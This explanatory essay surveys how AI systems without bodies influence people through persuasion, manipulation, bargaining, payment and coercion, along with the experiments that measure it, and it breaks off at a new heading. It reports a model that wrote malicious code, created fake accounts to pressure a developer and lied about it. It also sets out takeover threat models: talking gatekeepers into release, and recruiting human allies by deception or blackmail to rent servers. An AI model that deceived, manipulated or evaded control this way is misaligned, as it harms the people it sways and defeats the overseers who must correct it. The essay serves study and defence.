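# How far an AI without a body can shape what people decide and do, through persuasion, bargaining and paid work

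## How software that can only send messages and money gets people to act

A language model, the kind of AI system that chatbots run on, has learned to write replies from large amounts of text. An agent is a language model that works over many steps with tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. Neither has a body, but either can change things in the physical world if people act on its messages, agree to its terms or take its money. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, says an AI system influences a person when it gets them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. How large that influence is remains unclear. In studies, the most capable models now out-persuade skilled humans in short text conversations, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that they are as persuasive outside those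 studies.

Suppose an AI agent has to get a parcel from a flat in the north of a city to a locker in the south by six in the evening. It has an email account, a phone line with a synthetic voice and £50. Marta lives below the flat and works near the locker, so she could take the parcel there.

Suppose an AI agent needs someone to carry a parcel. It could truthfully tell Marta that the parcel holds a sick neighbour's spare inhaler and that the locker is two minutes from her office, then ask her to take it. It could send the same message when the parcel holds no inhaler, or add that everyone in the building except her has offered to help. It could offer to fill in the insurance claim she has been putting off if she carries the parcel. It could instead pay a courier from an online task market £15. It could threaten to send her landlord a photograph of the cat her lease forbids. If Marta has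 asked the agent for advice every day since spring, a passing suggestion might be enough.

### The routes

The true message about the inhaler is persuasion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and Marta can ring the neighbour, check the map and say no. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more widely, for any influence that a person could in theory resist, including manipulation as well as what it calls rational persuasion. A study that uses this wider definition and reports a "persuasive" model may therefore have measured honest argument, tricks or both.

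Manipulation bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. The imaginary inhaler is an easy case. The remark about the other neighbours is harder, because it might be true and still work mainly through guilt. Philosophers don't agree on what such cases have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the candidates into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion, and finds gaps in each. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips don't count, since the target usually notices them at once. The trickery account covers false beliefs but not peer pressure, and the pressure account doesn't cover misdirection. Joining the accounts with an "or" covers the examples but doesn't explain why they are all manipulation.

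Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body. AI systems may also learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that nobody can rule this out, because manipulation has no agreed definition and there are no reliable tools for measuring it.

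In bargaining, either side can refuse, so a deal needs terms that both prefer to no deal. Marta's walk-away value is the worst deal she would accept. She might carry the parcel if the agent does an hour of paperwork for her, but not if it does only ten minutes. An agent that estimates this value well can offer slightly more and keep the rest of the gain from the deal. Paid work is a simpler exchange in which the agent names a task and a price, and the courier accepts or declines.

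Coercion is influence by threatening to make someone worse off. Kiener, in *Coercion*, separates physical coercion, which moves or confines a body, from volitional coercion, which arranges a person's situation so that they comply to avoid harm. Software that can send only messages and money can use only the volitional kind. An offer is a proposal to make someone better off, so the line between pay and coercion depends on what "better" and "worse" are measured against. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still frames the debate, distinguished two baselines, what normally happens and what morally ought to happen. Suppose the software has given a courier five jobs a week for months and now writes that the jobs will stop unless he carries a parcel at half price. That is a threat measured against his usual week, but if nobody owes him the jobs, he loses nothing he had a moral claim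 to.

*Coercive Wage Offers* explains that this dispute bears on employment in general, because some philosophers think offers can coerce too. In Kiener's summary, Zimmerman holds that an offer coerces when the person making it also keeps the recipient from something better. An agent with £50 cannot shut a courier out of other work, but a system that handed out most of a city's deliveries could do so.

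Kiener also notes that most theorists count an act as coercion only if it succeeds. On that view, if Marta ignores the threat about the cat, nobody has coerced her, though the threat was still wrong. Anyone counting cases of AI "coercion" should therefore state whether they include all threats or only those that people gave in to.

A trusted adviser or companion has an ongoing influence that a single message lacks. Gausen, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, treats "relationship-seeking" as a distinct ability, meaning output that encourages users to treat the system as a social partner. She points out that a system can later use the rapport, and what it has learned about the person, to persuade more effectively. El-Sayed and colleagues add that long exchanges leave room for shifts in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews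 most of these conversations. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that people will defer to advice that an advertiser has paid to slant. But the same paper also points out that advertisers, campaigners and governments have refined persuasion for a long time, and that a language model may add very little if it cannot improve on the best messages humans already write.

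### What each route requires

Different routes require different things of the system, and skill with words is only one of them. The table marks something as "essential" if the route normally fails without it.

| Route | Channel to the person | Model of what the person wants | Credibility or accepted identity | Something to trade | Money | Memory over weeks | Way to check the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
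| Persuasion | Essential | Helpful | Essential | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Helpful |
| Manipulation | Essential | Essential, above all weak points | Essential, often false | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Helpful | Helpful |
| Bargaining | Essential | Essential, to estimate the walk-away value | Essential, since the other side must expect delivery | Essential | Helpful | Helpful in long deals | Essential |
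| Paid work | Essential | Helpful, to set the price | Helpful; payment up front can replace it | Unnecessary beyond the pay | Essential | Unnecessary | Essential |
| Coercion | Essential | Essential, above all fears | Essential, since an empty threat fails | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Helpful | Essential |
| Standing influence | Essential, and in regular use | Essential | Essential, built up over time | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Essential | Helpful |

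An AI agent needs to understand much less about people it pays than about people it persuades. A courier on a task market has already said what he wants, but to persuade someone, the agent has to find out what would move them. When it pays, though, the agent cannot see for itself whether the work was done. If the courier's task is to put a parcel in a locker, the agent can easily check with a photograph or a code from the locker's computer. It has no such check on a promise to vote a certain way in a secret ballot, so paying or threatening voters works much less well than convincing them.

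The system also needs an identity. It can present itself openly as an AI or pass for a person, and passing for a person can give it opportunities that it might not get otherwise. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies. AISI has also built RealityTest, a benchmark for whether systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, in both speech and text and in five languages.

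### Whose aim the system serves

An AI system may influence people because someone asked it to, or without anyone asking. If a person uses the system to influence others, the aim is that person's and the software is an instrument. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's work on the subject this way, citing the potential for people to misuse AI for manipulation. Most of the cases AISI lists are also of this type, including extremist groups that use AI to scale up recruitment.

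The other possibility is a system that pursues an aim nobody gave it. Tadepalli describes the classic fear that an AI that cannot yet act in the world on its own will convince humans to act for it. Gausen makes a related point about risks such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. A human may have to give the model access at some step, and the safeguards are then weakest where the model can influence that person.

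An AI system can also pursue a task people gave it by means they didn't request, and this has already happened. Semafor reported that during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code, set up accounts under invented names to urge a developer to add the code to a project, and then lied about what it had done. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in a statement quoted in Straight Arrow's *What is 'Social Engineering?'* that two models had used deception to pursue their assigned task without being told to, and that the attempts had failed.

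A model uses the same abilities whether a person sets its aim or it sets its own. A fake account that pressures a developer looks the same to the developer whether a criminal ordered it or a model came up with it alone. A test of how well a model can deceive therefore measures the ability behind both dangers, but whether the model will deceive without instructions has to be measured separately.

### How researchers measure influence

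Suppose an agent asks 100 people to carry a parcel and 40 agree. Some would have agreed to a bare request, so the figure is a poor measure of the agent's persuasiveness. Researchers therefore randomly assign people either to talk with the model or to join a control group, which has a neutral conversation or none. The groups then differ, on average, only in the treatment. If 40% of the people assigned to the model and 30% of the control group carry the parcel, the effect is 10 percentage points. The same result can be described as an increase of a third, or as an odds ratio of (40/60) ÷ (30/70), which is about 1.56. Headlines tend to use the descriptions that sound larger.

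Studies with larger groups can detect smaller effects. Sabour, Liu and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on financial and emotional decisions with 233 people (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025). If a sample that size were split into two equal groups and compared on a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the difference between them would have a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way. For AISI's 2025 experiments on political persuasion, which had over 76,000 participants, the same calculation gives less than one point. Real designs use more than two groups, which widens both margins.

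*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, for which a Google DeepMind team recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the policy studies, participants rated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either exchanging at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro or turning over cards with short written arguments. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures the effect of a conversation relative to slanted reading, and probably understates its effect relative to no persuasion at all.

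The mark on the scale records an attitude, meaning what people say they think. The researchers then measured behaviour by asking whether participants would sign a petition and whether they would give part of a guaranteed bonus ($3 in the US) to a non-profit that the team had secretly invented. Results for attitudes and behaviour can differ. In the health studies, the groups differed in how their preferences between two food supplements shifted, but the tests found no clear difference in who would pay for a trial or consult an adviser.

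The study also separates efficacy, how well a system influences people when it tries, from propensity, how often it tries. To measure propensity, a second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. When Gemini was instructed to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When it was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive, 8.8% did. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did, but the tests found no significant difference between the two versions' effects on participants, at least on policy questions. How often a model uses manipulative cues is therefore a poor guide to how much it will influence people, and a model with a large influence may use few of them.

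Cheaper methods don't test the model on real people it might influence. Gausen lists tests of whether a model refuses to manipulate, automated conversations with a simulated user, and attacks by expert testers. Developers can run these on every new model, but they capture mostly the model's behaviour, while influence also depends on who is listening, for how long and in what setting. Simulated people may also distort the model's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations with synthetic participants than in those with real ones.

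Even good experiments measure a message's effect on volunteers who read it to the end. Outside an experiment, that effect has to be multiplied by reach, the share of the intended people who receive the message and engage with it. If a message has a 10-point effect on its readers but only 2% of the population reads it, the effect across the population is 0.2 points.

- An experiment can show that a conversation caused a change, among people who agreed to take part.
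- A field trial can show whether a system gets results in an ordinary setting, where people are free to ignore it.
- A usage record, such as AISI's analysis of 177,000 tools for AI agents, can show what people use these systems for, but not what they would have done without them.
- An incident report can show that something has happened at least once, and how, but not how often to expect it.

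## Theoretical arguments about how much influence is possible

Experiments and incident reports cover only existing systems, and the evidence so far has not settled whether a far more capable one could talk people into almost anything. People were already arguing about this in 2002, when no software could keep up a real conversation.

### The case for very large influence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, kept hearing people propose that engineers run a powerful AI on sealed hardware, let it exchange text with one person, and release it only once they were sure it was safe. People who liked the plan told him they could not imagine any message that would make them release the AI. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI against them in a private chat. The other player, the gatekeeper, could resolve in advance to refuse whatever happened, but had to keep talking for at least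 two hours. Gatekeepers who had not released the AI by the end would get $10.

After two games, Yudkowsky wrote out full rules, which he says he had already followed. The AI player cannot offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count, because the gatekeeper has to choose to let it out. The gatekeeper can refuse for good reasons, bad reasons or none, but cannot stall by demanding something the AI player has no way to produce. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player says "here it is" and the game goes on. The gatekeeper decides alone, without a committee or friends to consult. Neither player may reveal anything except the result.

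Yudkowsky won both games, the second for a stake of $20. In a later essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he describes three more games against people who offered far larger stakes, such as $5,000. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, with three wins in five games overall. He has published no transcripts, and about his method he says only that he used no special trick.

The games suggest that failing to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists, because a human player can win against people who could not imagine losing. They are much weaker evidence of how often such arguments work. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five would fit any success rate from about 15% to 95%. They were not, since Yudkowsky picked the first two for their confidence and the last three were mostly curious. He calls his own results "strictly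 anecdotal evidence". Without transcripts, nobody can check whether the gatekeepers gave in for reasons that would move a real gatekeeper. For example, a player might release the AI because a public win would make other people take the danger seriously. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, reports two more wins but found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and rewrote them.

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists them as social manipulation, improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technological research and making money. The AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. Bostrom counts an ability as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined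 abilities of the rest of civilisation.

Much of this argument depends on Bostrom's definition. A system that out-argued everyone else put together would be formidable, but defining such a system doesn't show that anyone will build one. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, puts today's systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional persuader, counting their record both in and outside experiments. The definition also measures a system only against other persuaders. If minds are very hard to change, the best persuader in the world may still change few of them.

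Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, puts more weight on time than on brilliance. A canvasser gets a few minutes with each voter, while friends and partners get years, and Barnes thinks they probably affect people's views much more, though good data are scarce. An AI companion or assistant could give every user that much attention. Barnes describes three abilities a system might reach:

- With "highly competent persuasion", a person hears in advance that the AI may lie and fake videos, then talks to it for as long as they like. Half the time, they come away trusting it above other sources for the next few days.
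- A "companion bot" would, half the time, form an emotional bond with a user over some months and sway their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner does.
- An "assistant bot" would be right about everyday matters so often that, half the time, the user would come to prefer its advice to that of friends and let it filter the news.

Writing in the days of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, Barnes estimated the chance that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce each ability at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes gave the first a 15% chance and the other two 30% each, but calls these numbers "very made-up". At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours of human time, or 30 million ten-minute conversations to train on. Barnes cautions that such conversations would mostly measure attitudes, not lasting changes in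 behaviour.

Barnes's argument assumes that months with a chatbot would influence someone the way months with a partner do, which is doubtful because a partner also shares a home, friends and the consequences of bad advice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something close to the assistant bot. Its 3,160 participants used a custom chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and weekly surveys showed no clear build-up. However, participants had only four weeks with the chatbot before the persuasion began, and the researchers had told it to be subtle. The result is evidence against a version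 of Barnes's argument in which influence builds quickly, but a version in which trust grows over years remains untested.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky supposes AIs that can do only what a person working remotely can do. He assumes that training such a system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each.

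If those copies worked together against humanity, they would need servers that nobody could switch off. Karnofsky suggests that they could use deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later to recruit people to rent the servers for them. They could reward these allies with inventions or ways to make money. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might not notice anything odd. The copies could make some purchases without an ally, since cloud companies rent computers to customers they never meet.

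Persuasion is the easy part of this plan, because an ordinary recruiter with money can find people willing to rent servers. The plan is weaker on coordination, since Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs share an aim and act together. He answers the "balance of power" objection, that AIs belonging to rival companies and governments would hold each other back, by saying that what matters is the total strength of AIs against that of humans. This holds only if the AIs take the same side. They would also need human workers to keep power stations and chip factories running, which gives people some leverage. Jack Clark reports a disagreement about how long AI will depend on human labour in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks AI could do without it within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of that happening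 within twenty at less than 10%.

### The case for tight limits

In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to influence than most of us assume. Communication can last only if listeners gain from it on the whole, and they wouldn't if they believed everything they heard, because speakers would exploit them. Mercier therefore thinks people evolved to check claims against what they already know, weigh the arguments, and ask whether the speaker is well informed, means well and will answer for mistakes. When these checks fail, people reject true claims more often than they accept false ones. Odd beliefs still spread, but many people who profess them do so to impress or annoy others, and would be shocked to find them true.

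*Book Review*, an essay on Mercier's book, accepts that people are discriminating about what they believe but disputes his claim that deception is therefore rare and usually fails. A population can be hard to fool on average and still lose a lot of money to fraud, because fraudsters need only a few victims.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* accepts Mercier's account of trust but draws the opposite conclusion from it. It argues that a persuasive AI will more likely be a source people have good reason to believe than the pushy salesman they picture. An assistant that has been right about train times, tax forms and a child's rash for two years passes Mercier's checks honestly, and the user then has to notice the one answer that is slanted. Someone on Mercier's side could answer that trust about tax forms need not carry over to politics, and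 that people do notice slant. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, people with the arguing chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to call their chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it just as much.

Political campaigns support Mercier's view, because they spend heavily and change few votes. Barnes read the research and found that propaganda and misinformation had small effects, perhaps one or two percentage points of the vote. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. But Barnes adds that most of the interventions studied were tiny, such as a few minutes of television a week, so they are a poor guide to what hours of personal conversation would do.

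Even a chatbot with millions of users gets little of their attention for politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. If a chatbot raised politics unprompted in other conversations, users might notice that it was trying to influence them.

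Rivals limit influence too, since a campaign with a persuasive AI will usually face another campaign with one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that contests now settled by human skill could come to depend on who has the strongest system, so a campaign could beat a rival that has a better case. It also says, as Clark quotes it, that cheap and widely available persuasion could help small charities and public defenders against richer opponents. Equal tools limit the net effect when both sides reach the same people. They limit it much less in a private chat, where nobody from the other side is there to answer. A fraud victim, for example, seldom hears from an anti-fraud campaign at the right moment.

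### A model of mass persuasion

A simple product shows how these limits combine:

extra acts = people approached × share who engage × effect on those who engage

Suppose an AI system asks 1,000,000 people to sign a petition, and 1% of them, or 10,000, stop to talk. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 19.7 percentage points on signing a real petition. If the effect were the same here, the system would gain 10,000 × 0.197 = 1,970 signatures it would not otherwise have had, or about 0.2% of the people it asked.

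The 1% is an assumption, but it is close to what one experiment found. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The next table shows how the result changes with other shares.

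| Share who engage | People who engage | Extra signatures | Share of those approached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 197 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,970 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 9,850 | 1% |
| 20% | 200,000 | 39,400 | 3.9% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 197,000 | 19.7% |

Doubling any one of the three terms doubles the result, but some have more room to grow than others. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight persuasion strategies, and their effects ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points. With 1% engaging, those effects would yield 1,620 and 2,370 signatures. Even a perfect persuader, who got a signature from every person who stopped and would otherwise have refused, could gain at most 10,000, about five times the original figure. Raising engagement from 1% to 100% would multiply the original figure by a hundred. So when the audience is strangers, reach matters most, and a system that is much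 better at arguing gains little if few people stop to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that exposure or engagement may be the main bottleneck.

The 19.7 points may be too high outside a study, since the participants were paid for their attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. They were thinking of video adverts that viewers cannot skip, so it is doubtful that the figure applies to a chatbot. If it did, the 1,970 signatures would fall to about 276.

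Velez and colleagues' trial allows a better estimate of how much each term shrinks, because it measured both. A single open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times the 0.034 from eight weeks of quiet persuasion. Part of the gap arose because getting the arguing chatbot raised the share of people who met at least one of its arguments by only 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached, about a fifth of 0.36. Reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and a weaker effect on those reached for a factor of about five.

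The weaker effect is not very surprising, given how little the chatbot said about basic income. In conversations where it raised the subject, its sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversations. "Engaging" with a persuader can mean a ten-minute debate or a passing remark, and the simple model treats both the same. A company that already runs a popular chatbot has little trouble getting people to talk to it, but it is harder to get them to talk about the right subject for long enough without their noticing why.

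### When one person is enough

The model also gives every act equal weight. That is reasonable for signatures, but not for giving an AI system a password, because only someone who has the password, such as an engineer, can share it, however many other people the system persuades.

An engineer or safety auditor reads the system's output because it is their job, so the model's share of people who engage is close to 100%. There may also be no rival persuader in the conversation. The two strongest limits on mass persuasion, scarce attention and rivals, therefore give little protection here. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* names auditors as people whom a misaligned system, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, might try to sway. As Gausen warned, safeguards can be weakest where they depend on such a person. Vigilance still gives protection, probably more than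 usual, because handing over a password can end someone's career, while signing a petition carries little risk. The 19.7-point figure is therefore not a sound estimate for this case.

Low odds matter less if an agent can try many people and needs only one of them to agree. If each person agrees with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people agrees is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, asking 100 people gives a 63% chance of success, and asking 300 gives 95%. If p is 0.1%, reaching 95% requires asking about 3,000 people. An agent that can send 3,000 emails in an afternoon could therefore succeed even if its average effect is too small for most experiments to detect.

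The formula leaves out people who refuse and then warn somebody. Suppose that each person has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of reporting the approach, that everyone else ignores it, and that the first report ends the attempt. The agent then has a one in six chance of getting an agreement before a report, however many people it could have asked. If people were ten times less likely to report, the chance would rise to two in three. Easy reporting can thus protect an organisation even when some of its staff would agree.

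Real attempts to win people over won't be independent, because an agent may learn from each refusal and improve, or it may repeat the same mistake with everyone. Requiring two people to approve an action helps a great deal if the agent has to win each of them over separately. If it has a 1% chance with each person, its chance with any given pair is 1 in 10,000. The requirement helps less if the first person to agree then tries to persuade the second.

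The original AI-box game gave one gatekeeper sole power and ruled out colleagues, so it tested none of this. Yudkowsky noted in 2002 that where security was lax, a real AI might only have to persuade a night janitor with a mobile phone. He also sketched a version with several gatekeepers, in which the AI could talk to any of them in secret and any of them could tell the others about it, truthfully or not. He said he had no time to run it himself.

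## Experiments on changing opinions

Most large experiments on AI persuasion are about political opinions, because participants can easily mark these on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The experiments show how far recent models shift people's opinions and what makes some models more persuasive than others.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. There were three, with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants, or 76,977 in all. Each participant, an adult in the UK, talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and the model argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation had seven exchanges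 and lasted nine minutes.

The newest version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in the study moved opinions by an average of 11.8 points compared with the control group. The average doesn't show how many people changed their opinions, or by how much. An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

Conversation persuaded people more than reading did. GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further when it talked with them than when they read a 200-word message it had written, an advantage of 41%. For the larger GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.6 points, or 52%. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but their study was smaller, and a small sample can easily miss a three-point difference.

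Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several ways to make a model more persuasive, including making it bigger. They measured size by the computing used to train a model, and a tenfold increase was associated with an effect about 1.6 points larger. However, they found no clear link between size and persuasion among models whose final training AI companies had done with their own methods. For example, the two versions of GPT-4o in the study are probably the same size, yet the one from March 2025 moved people 3.5 points further than the one from August 2024. If the overall trend continued, a model would need more than 100 times the computing of the largest models of the time to gain that much from size alone.

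The difference between the two versions was their post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text, when its developers shape how it replies. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so they did their own post-training, using two methods aimed purely at persuasion.

The first was to train models to imitate the persuader in about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

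The second method was selection. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o, which they called a reward model, to predict how persuasive a reply would be at any point in a conversation. They trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. Across two models from Meta's openly available Llama family, selection added 2.3 points. It helped the smaller model most, raising its effect from about 6 points to about 9, which fits the paper's headline figure of "as much as 51%" for post-training.

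When a reward model selected its replies, a model that fits on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use this technique to get around the safeguards on large commercial models. The concern is real, but the system they tested would not run on a laptop, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o. Anyone copying it would also need tens of thousands of conversations with measured results. For models that companies had already finished, selection added only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models write much the same reply each time, which leaves the reward model little to choose from.

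Changing the prompt, the written instructions a model gets before it starts, is much cheaper. The researchers compared a basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as possible, with seven others based on theories of persuasion. Some told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out the person's views before arguing. The most effective prompt told it to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, which is where the 27% figure comes from. The prompts about moral values and drawing people out did worse than the basic one.

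Personalisation added the least, 0.4 points on average and no more than one point in any version. In some conversations the model knew the participant's starting opinion and the reasons they had given for it. In others, the researchers also used details such as age, education and party to train the model or choose its replies. The small effect is some reassurance to people who worry that AI will exploit personal data to find everyone's weak spot, though an email account or a year of chats would reveal much more than the data used here. A model without the personal details could also learn a good deal from what the person typed during the conversation, so the comparison may understate how much personal information helps a model persuade.

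### More claims and less accuracy

The methods that worked all led models to make more factual claims. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the prompt about facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 with other prompts. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across every combination of model, prompt and training they tried, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect.

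They also checked whether the claims were true. A language model with web search rated 466,769 of them for accuracy, and on a sample of messages its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate. But changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
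|---|---|---|
| Selecting the best reply (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not clearly different from zero | +4.9 |
| Newer instead of older GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to invent information (largest Llama) | −0.7, not clearly different from zero | −2.5 |

The prompt about facts and evidence also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts.

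The evidence suggests that lies do not persuade better than the truth. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, as the last row of the table shows, though this was a weak test because the instruction changed only a small share of the claims. The researchers also found that, once they accounted for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones made no measurable difference. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that the errors may be a by-product of quantity, because a model told to produce many facts runs out of reliable ones and fills the gap with weaker material.

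Even as a by-product, false claims can be numerous. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the AI model, prompt and training used. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Each contained about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation in the study. Removing the false claims would not necessarily leave a fair argument. David Rand, a senior author of the paper, told AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

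### Voters in three countries

Many people are unsure about policy questions such as how to pay for social care, so their opinions on them may be unusually easy to change. People tend to hold firmer views of well-known politicians. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change those views too. It appeared in Nature at the same time as the Science study, and Rand was a senior author of both.

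In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model before the 2024 presidential election. The model argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump over three rounds of messages. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Online reading notes with the same title as the paper report how much people's ratings of one candidate shifted in warmth relative to the other. The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day.

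| Election | Shift in candidate preference (points out of 100) | Effect on intended votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | about 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | about 10 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | about 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The figures for votes compare people whose chatbot argued for one candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the rival, so they combine the shifts toward each candidate. From before the conversation to after it, Americans' answers moved 2.1 points toward Harris when the chatbot argued for her and 1.4 points toward Trump when it argued for him.

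The American effect is the smallest, probably because most voters had made up their minds about Trump years earlier. An experiment in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs, supports this explanation. Few people had spent years thinking about psychedelics, and a chatbot in favour of legalisation moved strong opponents by almost 15 points. The experiments also used different models and instructions, so the comparison between countries is only suggestive.

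In the Canadian and Polish experiments, telling chatbots to argue without facts or evidence cut their effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to the reading notes. Removing personalisation made no clear difference. Both results agree with the Science study. The result on facts is stronger evidence than a correlation between claims and persuasion, because the researchers randomly chose which chatbots could use facts. Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, but accuracy did not predict how persuasive a chatbot was.

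Researchers disagree about how much these effects matter. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote, so even the American figures look large by comparison. In the published reviews, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one of Nature's referees doubted that two or three points on a 100-point scale would have a real influence on a national election, where many other messages compete for attention. Another referee pointed out that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed their view very little. In the figures for intended votes, some people did say they would vote differently, which partly answers that objection, but nobody checked how they voted on election day.

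The chatbots were less successful at getting supporters to turn out. In the US, people who talked with a chatbot on their own side rated their likelihood of voting about two points higher than those who talked with one on the other side. Many had already put it at 100%, which left little room for an increase. In Canada, neither candidate's supporters became clearly more likely to vote, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's did.

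### AI against human persuaders

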